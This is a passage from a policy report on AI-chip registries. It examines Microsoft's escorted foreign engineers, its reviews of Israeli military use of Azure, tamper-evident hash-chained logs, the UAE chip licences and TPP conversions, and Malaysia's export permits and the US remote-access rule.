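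Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review called Lockbox screened requests for anything of concern. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities in interviews. Fox News reported that the Pentagon's IT agency told ProPublica it used escorts in "select unclassified environments" where it needed specialists to diagnose advanced problems. Nobody has shown publicly that an escorted engineer attacked a government system, and ProPublica thought it difficult to know whether one had.

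Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped to develop the arrangement, argued that audit logs and other safeguards left only minimal risk. He has a point, because an expert can read a log later and recognise what the escort missed. The serving escort also expected that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but did not know whether they would catch it before it did damage. Delay does less harm in a registry. If there is an expert with a reason to check the log, they may still be able to trace a missing chip even if they read it a month late.

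Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed its use of escorts to the government in its security plans. The February 2025 plan, obtained by ProPublica, is 125 pages long and first mentions the escorts about two thirds of the way through. It states that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel" but not that some of those people were foreigners working in China. The Pentagon's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called this a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

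Kratos, an outside assessor that Microsoft chose and paid, had also examined Microsoft's controls. Operators also choose and pay the assessors who write their SOC 2 reports. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos "vehemently" denied a former Microsoft employee's suggestion that its approval was for sale, citing its accreditation and outside audits.

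A filing to a chip registry could mislead in the same way. An operator could truthfully report that "authorised personnel" had moved 500 chips, without mentioning that they worked for a foreign customer. An official who did not know how data centres divide their work would have no reason to ask who they were.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within weeks of the first report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter to Microsoft about a "breach of trust", a new third-party audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica could not obtain the letter. It also reported that the department later changed its rules for all cloud vendors. Staff from adversarial countries may no longer work on the department's systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they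 give access to. Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, and record the country of origin, commands run and settings changed. Microsoft said it was committed to meeting the new requirements.

A host state could copy the logging rule almost word for word. The rule on qualifications would be harder to copy. The Pentagon's problem came from hiring more than from a shortage of American experts, since Microsoft set the pay and its contractors recruited people mainly for their clearances. A host state with few specialists would do better to choose and pay its own log readers, even if it had to hire them from abroad.

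### Two reviews of the Israeli military's use of Azure

Logs of customers' use have a different limit, because the operator may have promised not to look at what customers are doing. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to complaints from employees and the public about its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. The company had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

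Microsoft acknowledged that the review was limited because the company cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry runs on other companies' clouds.

In August, the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine published a joint investigation based on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said that it had been unaware of any such surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli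 military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

Microsoft then hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, for a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. About six weeks later, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

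The May statement dealt mainly with harm to people in Gaza and the second review with mass surveillance, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But in May Microsoft had also found no breach of its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance, and that conclusion looks much weaker after September. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that the ministry had a chance to show that its use was permitted, but still does not state outright that the ministry broke the terms.

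The second review went further than the first without opening the customer's files. Microsoft, Covington and the consultants worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith said that, for privacy reasons, Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", a rule that presumably covered the first review too. Microsoft probably already had much of the material in May. Since then, journalists had named a unit, a country and a type of data, so the reviewers knew where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

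Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings or rejecting any of the limits it had set itself. It promised tighter reviews before signing national-security contracts and more guidance for staff, who can now raise concerns anonymously through a new channel, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also reports. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) objects that nobody established what data the military had stored or how it had used that data.

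Microsoft's records tied a named customer to a service, an amount and a country without anyone opening a file, which is encouraging for a registry. If Dutch law had required operators to report the consumption of very large customers, a Dutch regulator could have learned that a foreign defence ministry was storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands. Similarly, an operator could report that a company rented 2,000 AI chips at one site for three months, but not what the company did with them. The name on the account would be only as reliable as the operator's customer identity checks.

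A host state could try to pass a law requiring operators to open customers' files. Smith based the refusal to open files on company policies, contracts and commitments to customers, and a statute can override some contracts. But a foreign customer's home country may forbid the disclosure, and a customer can encrypt its data so that the operator cannot read it. The customer can also move to another operator. Microsoft notes press reports that the Israeli ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, where a different company would hold the usage records.

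Even Microsoft's headquarters may not have known everything about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the company investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about this. The subsidiary's chief stepped down after the investigation. A host state would normally deal with the local subsidiary, so it should ask headquarters to confirm the figures it receives.

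### How a log can reveal later changes

Nobody has publicly accused Microsoft of rewriting a log in any of these episodes, but a registry would give operators a motive to do so. An operator that discovers a missing shipment of chips could change the entry for the day they left. A well-established way to make such a change visible is to combine an append-only log, digital signatures and a copy held by someone else.

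In an append-only log, staff can add entries at the end but cannot edit or delete earlier ones. Software alone cannot guarantee this, because the operator's administrators control the software. The log therefore also carries a fingerprint (a "hash") for each entry, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text that gives the same one. The computation also takes in the fingerprint of the entry before it:

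*fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *fₙ₋₁* the previous fingerprint, *H* the formula and *fₙ* the new fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every log entry up to that point.

Suppose entry 5,000 records that a technician moved a chip from a rack to the loading dock, and a month later someone changes "loading dock" to "storeroom". The fingerprint of entry 5,000 no longer matches its text. If the forger recomputes the fingerprint, entry 5,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An operator that controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint and leave no trace.

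If the operator sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour, it can still rewrite its own log, but the rewritten version will not produce the fingerprints the regulator already holds. The operator also signs each fingerprint with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can make it, so the operator cannot later claim that the regulator invented the fingerprint.

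The regulator does not need to receive the entries themselves. The operator can keep customers' details private and hand over the relevant entries only during an investigation, when the regulator can check them against the fingerprints. But a regulator that holds only fingerprints can prove that someone altered the log, not restore the original text. The regulator can also tell that something has stopped when an hourly delivery fails to arrive. This would have revealed the September 2024 fault only if the fingerprints covered the numbered entries and signals from each machine, since a central log can go on producing fingerprints while some of its agents send nothing.

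These measures protect an entry only after the operator has written it. If a technician records a chip as "in storage" while loading it into a van, the log will preserve the false statement with a valid signature. The same is true of an account that a front company opened under its own name. An action that the software never records, as in Copilot Studio, has no fingerprint. Even a perfect record of an escort running "fix_servers.sh" would not show what the script did.

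## Microsoft's licensed chips in the United Arab Emirates

A cloud operator can keep careful records of its chips but answer for them mainly to a foreign government. Until July 2026, Microsoft needed the US Commerce Department's permission to bring advanced AI chips into the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and it accepted conditions on their use to get it. The amounts Microsoft published also show how a registry's figures could be misread, because several news outlets mistook them for a count of chips.

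### Approvals and deliveries

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that licences from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip that dates from 2020, in the United Arab Emirates, using a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of GB300s, which are far more powerful.

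Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Semafor that the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, 2025). He said he hoped that G42, an Emirati AI company, would one day get its own licences. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith sits on G42's board. The board's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of the country's president.

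Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but did not give a number. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) linked the delivery to the November approval, which suggests that the chips were G42's. Microsoft does not seem to have announced how many of its own GB300s have arrived, and the number can't be worked out from a licence, which covers only what a company may ship.

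Then the United States largely stopped requiring licences for these buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule, in effect since 10 July 2026, that lets UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. G42 and a related company, Core42, have the same right until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply to keep it unless they have "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define this phrase. G42 plans to meet the condition by becoming mostly American-owned, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The nationality of a chip's owner could therefore change without the chip being moved.

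### How many chips make 60,400 A100-equivalents

An A100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and one modern chip can provide many of them. But the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", and TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs on their way to the UAE* even described the shipment as around 60,400 A100s. Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE* quoted the equivalence correctly but also wrote of "tens of thousands" of chips.

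US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = T × b*

Here *T* is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Many chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and the highest result counts. According to Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip in a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. One such chip therefore counts as about 12 A100s, and 60,400 A100-equivalents come to about 5,000 chips.

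Microsoft doesn't explain its conversion and may have used a different one. With 16-bit numbers, which are more common in training models, the GB300's chip performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second. That makes it equivalent to only eight A100s and raises the estimate to about 7,500 chips. Nvidia puts 72 of these chips in a rack, so Microsoft's licences probably cover between 70 and 105 racks.

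The older licences are harder to convert into chip counts because Microsoft hasn't published the mix of A100s and newer chips. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, a little over three times that of an A100. The 21,500 A100 equivalents could therefore be 10,000 A100s and 3,600 newer chips, for a total of 13,600, or 2,000 A100s and 6,150 newer chips, for a total of 8,150.

| Approval | Published amount | In A100-equivalents | Estimated physical chips |
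|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Biden administration | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 21,500 | Between 6,800 and 21,500 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 60,400 | 5,000 to 7,500 |
| G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Up to 280,000–420,000 | Up to 35,000, or more if G42 buys weaker chips |

G42's approval is about five to seven times larger than Microsoft's when both are converted to the same unit, although its stated figure is smaller. The term "GB300" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses it for a module that combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor. If the Commerce Department meant modules, G42 could buy 70,000 AI chips.

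The misreading also distorts comparisons with the wider agreement between the two countries. Middle East Eye reports that the UAE was originally going to receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 400,000 going to projects run by American firms and 100,000 to G42. The September licences cover 1% to 1.5% of one year's total, but they would appear to cover 12% if Microsoft's 60,400 were read as a count of chips.

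An inspector who expected 60,400 chips and found 5,000 would report that more than 90% were missing. A total in A100-equivalents can also hide changes. If an operator lost 100 of the new chips and brought in 1,200 A100s, the total would stay the same.

A registry therefore has to list individual chips by model and serial number. The state can calculate total computing power from such a list, and recalculate it if the formula changes, but it cannot identify the chips from the total alone.

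### What Microsoft reports, and to whom

US law generally keeps export licences confidential, including Microsoft's. The best public account of their conditions is Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, which relies on unnamed sources. According to two of them, a licence for a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE required the company to keep out anyone on the Commerce Department's blacklist, anyone working for an organisation with headquarters in China, and personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nobody from the embargoed countries could use the chips to train models. A third source said that the Commerce Department approved the licence in September 2024 and that the licence also barred people under US Treasury sanctions. Microsoft and the department declined to comment.

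Microsoft would have needed entry logs, sign-in logs and reliable information about its customers to show that it was complying. The conditions Axios describes therefore mostly concern who uses the chips. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft had to give the department serial numbers or report when a chip moved or broke, although its inventory process could probably have supplied most of this information.

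The licensing process required a company to apply before it shipped chips, which gave the Commerce Department information in advance and let officials ask questions or refuse. Since the July 2026 rule, Microsoft has not had to apply for ordinary shipments to the UAE. It still needs a licence if the end use or end user falls under a separate restriction, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 adds another limit. BIS, the department's export agency, expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

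Exporters still have to keep records. In the rule, BIS refers to a five-year retention period for shipments under licences and licence exceptions. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes the approved companies as receiving AI chips without a licence or an exception, but the general record-keeping duty very likely covers them too. In practice, though, the records stay with the company until an official asks for them.

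Customs data fills only part of the gap. Companies file electronic declarations for goods that leave the United States, but Nvidia's chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi is subject to US export law, but nobody has to file a US export declaration for it because it doesn't pass through an American port.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check whether they can restructure licensed shipments to use the new exceptions, but BIS does not explain in the rule whether the old conditions on access and training still apply to chips Microsoft had already installed under its licences. If they do, two identical servers in one hall could be subject to different conditions, and the registry would need to record which licence or exception each server arrived under.

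### What G42 and the Emirati authorities receive

Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in April 2024, alongside Microsoft's investment. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework "between two private companies", which they developed in consultation with both governments. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the agreement in response. The agreement commits the two companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identity.

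This list is broad, and the commitment on customers' identity would help establish who uses the chips. But Microsoft's summary gives only the subjects of the commitments. It doesn't show whether G42 receives an inventory of Microsoft's chips, how often anyone reports, or whether either government can enforce a contract between two companies.

More information is public about the chips G42 buys for itself. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approval of these purchases conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). G42 keeps regulated chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls, staff screening and continuous logging. It also intends to track the use of computing power cryptographically.

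G42 is also working on a "common operating picture", a system for sharing information about the chips with the Americans. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* claims that it gives "US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over US-origin AI chips in the country. Another embassy page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, says G42 is still piloting it. In April 2026 the US State Department had said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It is probably safest to treat the system as a trial.

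If it works, it could be closer to a live chip registry than anything Microsoft has described publicly. But the intended audience is American, and even the UAE embassy presents visibility for US partners as the achievement.

The UAE has its own controls on trade in sensitive goods, its customs service presumably receives import declarations, and BIS stations an export control officer in the country who works with local officials. According to the Commerce Department, the UAE also committed in its May 2025 agreement with Washington to prevent diversion and control access to the technology. To keep that promise without relying on others' evidence, the UAE would need some record of the chips. It is not publicly known whether any Emirati agency has one.

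Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles may make up for some of this, since as national security adviser he can presumably find out what G42 knows. That information would be useful for intelligence, but it would be poor evidence for a registry, because G42 buys and operates chips and is a business partner of Microsoft, so it has an interest in what the registry records.

### The Validated End User programme

The United States has tried a more systematic way to supervise foreign data centres. Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, BIS vets an operator once, and suppliers can then send it chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Biden administration expanded the programme in January 2025 as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that limited how much computing power most countries could import.

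The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains how this would have worked. The company that owned the chips had to apply and meet standards for ownership, supply chains, staff and cybersecurity. Other companies might own the building, guard it, manage its digital security or use the computing power, so an applicant that couldn't vouch for everything itself had to name them, and BIS could require written assurances from them.

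A host state could adopt this part of the design almost unchanged. It would help with leased buildings like Oracle's, because one applicant would have to identify everyone involved.

BIS's planned method of counting the chips is less suitable. BIS gave each country an allocation measured in TPP and published a dashboard tracking how much exporters had used. But approved operators had separate allocations, so their chips did not count towards the country's total. Suppose an unapproved company imported 5,000 GB300 chips, worth 300 million TPP, then gained approval and imported 5,000 more. The national figure would include only the first 5,000. Hyperscalers were obvious candidates for approval, so a host state that used the dashboard as its register could have missed most of the largest data centres.

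BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. Parts of it remain in the regulations, including a worldwide licence requirement that BIS enforces only for certain places and buyers. The Validated End User programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, so its original version may have survived. The expanded version is now better seen as a design than as a working source of records.

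The July 2026 list for the UAE still approves companies in advance but drops much of the accounting. G42's exemption has no publicly stated quantity limit, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 blank and lists no sites for the American companies. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other countries. The American export records that host states hope to rely on could then become less detailed as shipments grow.

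### Strict safeguards that outsiders cannot check

Microsoft argues that its safeguards are strict and cites its licences as proof. It was one of the few companies to obtain them under Biden and the first under Trump, which it attributes to the "substantial work" it did to meet cybersecurity and national security conditions. It describes the safeguards behind the September 2025 licences as "updated and stringent".

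The argument has some force. Axios reported that the US government delayed the earlier approval over concerns that the technology could end up in China, so officials evidently did not approve the application automatically. Microsoft also had a strong reason to comply, because after a serious breach it could have lost future licences in a country where it planned to spend $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. But a licence shows only that officials accepted Microsoft's plans, not that Microsoft carried them out. Microsoft says its compliance system follows auditing standards, but it published no audit results with its account of the licences.

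Lawmakers have worried mostly about G42. A House committee on China found in 2024 that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese companies involved in surveillance and military research. G42 promised to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its Chinese investments, although Bloomberg reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken them over.

Secrecy became part of the dispute after the July 2026 rule. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department what analysis it had done of the risk that groups linked to China's military might use G42's chips, and requested copies. Her questions concerned the rule, not the terms of Microsoft's licences. But a small host state's regulator is unlikely to learn more than Warren, who is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls and still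 had to ask whether an analysis existed.

Warren also cited press reports that the department's staff had warned about diversion to China. She pointed out that companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had reportedly invested half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency business belonging to President Trump's family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Whether or not there was a conflict, the episode weakens the case for leaving supervision to the exporting state, because a host state cannot control how strictly Washington enforces its rules or when it changes them.

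An operator could give the host state a confidential list of chips, with their serial numbers and locations, without publishing security details that would help someone break into a data centre or compromising the privacy customers expect. The cheapest way to start would be a law requiring operators to send the host state a copy of any report about chips on its territory that they file with a foreign government. The host state would then learn as much as Washington does, at little extra cost to the operator, as long as American law allowed the operator to share the report.

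Even a full set of copies would leave out some chips, because American records cover only goods under American export law. According to Il Foglio, Chinese technology filled G42's data centres until about 2024. Chips designed and made in China might never appear in a report to Washington, and smuggled chips would not appear either. The UAE is also a major transit point for goods, so some chips that arrive there are on their way to another country. Customs officers could record serial numbers when chips enter and leave, so that the host state would know which ones had stayed.

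## Malaysia, Oracle and the question of who uses the chips

Microsoft had to accept conditions on who could use its chips before it could import them into the UAE, whereas Malaysia's data centres grew without even having to name their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. A register of every chip in Malaysia would therefore still leave out much of what the US government wants to know, because it would not show who uses them.

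### How the industry grew and who oversees it

Much of the construction is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their energy use, and Johor had cheap land and labour. InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025) counted 22 data centres running in Johor in January 2025, eight under construction and more than 30 planned, but that count is now old. In November 2026, analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) put the national pipeline of projects with a secured electricity supply at 12.3 gigawatts, almost nine times the capacity in the industry estimate. Developers may not build all of it, and neither figure separates AI chips from ordinary servers.

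American export controls probably created some of this demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that in the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV that hyperscalers in the country were "generally western-dominated" and mostly used their capacity internally, The Straits Times reported. He could be right about the hyperscalers even if half of all capacity serves China, because smaller operators could account for most of the Chinese business.

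Responsibility for the chips is divided among several government bodies. The Investment, Trade and Industry Ministry tracks approved projects and administers the controls on strategic goods. The Customs Department holds the shipping declarations, and the Digital Ministry is drafting the data-centre bill. The police answer to the Home Ministry. A registry would need records from at least the trade ministry and Customs, and the government would have to decide which ministry keeps it.

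There seem to be no public figures for how many officials enforce the chip controls or how many data centres they inspect. The trade ministry has said its regular monitoring includes "verification visits", but not whether these involve counting chips or asking about customers.

### The July 2025 permit

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting US-origin high-performance AI chips from the country, or moving them through it to another country, needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the requirement to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's version of the same report gives it as "July last year", which agrees with the other accounts.

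The ministry relied on a catch-all clause for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The clause requires a person or company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving such goods if they know, or reasonably suspect, that someone will misuse them. The duty falls on whoever ships the chips, so the data centre that housed them may have nothing to report.

Malaysia requires a permit to export AI chips but no licence to import them. Suppose a company brings in 1,000 chips and later gets permits to send 200 to Thailand. The permit file records the 200 departures, but the regulator can't use it to confirm that the other 800 are still in Malaysia, because it has no record of the arrivals. The company could also rent all 800 to a company in Beijing without a permit, since the chips wouldn't leave Malaysia.

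In November 2026, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, faced allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centres. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had asked for one. Two days later he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for its own use in the data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*. The next day his ministry said it would check with customs whether any chips had left the country, and denied that it had cleared anyone. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, reported on 19 November that customs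 and enforcement agencies would help with the checks.

Johari's statements about re-exports are hard to reconcile. On 12 November he said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to a Bernama report relayed by The Vanguard USA. At the APEC meetings in Shenzhen the same month, he said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had done this (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). He may have been repeating an allegation the first time and describing the evidence the second. Sixteen months after the permit requirement began, the Digital Ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could be used against re-exports, so the government seems unsure what the requirement covers.

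Johari wanted to examine shipping manifests to find out who had sent what, and when. That would help find a company that declared its exports but had no permit. A smuggler who described the servers as something else would be much harder to find, unless customs had recorded the serial numbers on arrival.

### What the remote-access rule requires

The US remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies even when chips do not move. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now treats some changes of customer as transfers of the chip.

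The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts the licensing duty on exporters who know their chips will serve restricted customers. If a data centre starts serving such customers after delivery, the duty falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The data centre can be in any country. The restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

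A licence is required when restricted companies get access to more than 12 million TPP, the measure of processing performance in US export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. The GB300's chips have roughly 60,000 TPP each, so about 200 of them, which fill fewer than three racks, would reach the limit. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work and resources.

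Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the chips used by different customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one site, the operator would be well under the limit if it counted each company separately, but over it if it counted them together. A registry that kept only the combined figure could not be recalculated if BIS later decided that customers should be counted separately.

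Suppliers must ask data centres about their customer checks, which have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre fails to answer and the supplier ships without resolving this, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission.

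For the operator, a proper customer check would go through several steps:

1. Identify the company that signs the contract and the one that pays, using registration papers and bank details.
2. Trace its shareholders up to the ultimate parent, and look for control by other means, such as voting agreements.
3. Ask whether the customer resells capacity or trains models for someone else. The rule covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains or supplies models for a company inside them.
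4. Add up the computing power that each corporate group rents across linked sites.
5. Repeat the check when the ownership, the use or the amount changes.

The second and third steps are the difficult ones. A Singapore company may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a Chinese firm, so "Singapore" in the customer field would be accurate but useless. Learning about resale depends on what the customer is willing to say. Katten advises operators to ban resale to restricted companies in their contracts and to keep the right to audit and suspend customers. Colocation companies may have to get much of this information from tenants who run the machines themselves.

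Operators that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that an application alone is not enough. The rule doesn't define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to read it as more than 12 million TPP (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

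The separate licence requirement for shipping chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The National Law Review notes that the rule also formally removed the Data Center Validated End User authorisation described in the UAE case. BIS can therefore no longer use that authorisation to vet an operator in advance.

### One server and three tenants

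In this example, an operator in Johor runs a hall of 100 servers with eight H100s each, and a Malaysian bank rents all of them. When the bank's contract ends, either a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing rents the servers, or a Malaysian reseller rents them and sells all the capacity to that parent. The table tracks one of the servers, which never leaves its rack. A "location check" is any test of where a chip is, whether by an inspector or by software.

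| Record | Bank as tenant | Beijing-owned company as tenant | Reseller as tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: chip types, serial numbers, site, owner, operator | As registered | No change | No change |
| Inventory: status | Running | Running, perhaps after some idle days | Running, perhaps after some idle days |
| Location check | Johor | No change | No change |
| Customer record: account holder | Malaysian bank | Singapore company | Malaysian reseller |
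| Customer record: ultimate parent | Malaysian | Chinese | Malaysian |
| Customer record: actual user | Bank | Singapore company | Beijing company, if the operator asks and the reseller answers truthfully |
| US licence for this use | Not needed | Needed | Needed, since the rule covers indirect access |

The Beijing company or its subsidiary would have 800 chips, which at about 15,800 TPP each come to 12.64 million TPP, over the limit. An inspector who opened the server and checked its serial numbers against the register would find every entry correct in all three cases. Telemetry might show a different pattern of work after the change, but not who ordered it. In the reseller case, even a fairly good customer record would contain nothing alarming.

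The server's entry alone doesn't show whether a licence is needed, because that depends on how many other servers the tenant has. Ninety-four of these servers would give the tenant 752 chips and 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit, and a 95th would exceed it. A registry therefore has to link each chip to a customer and each customer to a corporate group.

A tenant could also rent 60 servers from each of two unconnected operators. Each operator would count 480 chips, or about 7.6 million TPP, and apparently neither would need a licence for this customer. Neither would know that the tenant had 960 chips. A host state that received both customer records could add them up, so it has a good reason to want a register even if operators obey the American rule.

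### Oracle, ByteDance and the operator's conflict of interest

Oracle announced in October 2024 that it planned to invest more than $6.5 billion in AI and cloud computing in Malaysia. Press and analysts' reports have since named ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as a large renter of Oracle's capacity, including in Johor. This arrangement is plausible but unproven. The two companies do not appear to have published a contract, a site or a number of chips for Malaysia, and Oracle does not seem to have clearly confirmed or denied the arrangement in public. InfoCom named ByteDance among the companies with large projects in Malaysia, mainly in Johor, but did not mention it renting from Oracle.

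Oracle has acknowledged that its business with ByteDance outside Malaysia matters to it. In its June 2024 annual report, when a new US law threatened TikTok, it warned investors that its revenue and profits would suffer if it could no longer host the app and could not reuse the capacity in time.

As an American company, Oracle can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country-based licence if the exporter files the monthly reports. But WilmerHale points out that the control on restricted customers has no exception for data centres run by US companies. If ByteDance rents more than 12 million TPP from Oracle in Malaysia, Oracle would probably need a licence to continue.

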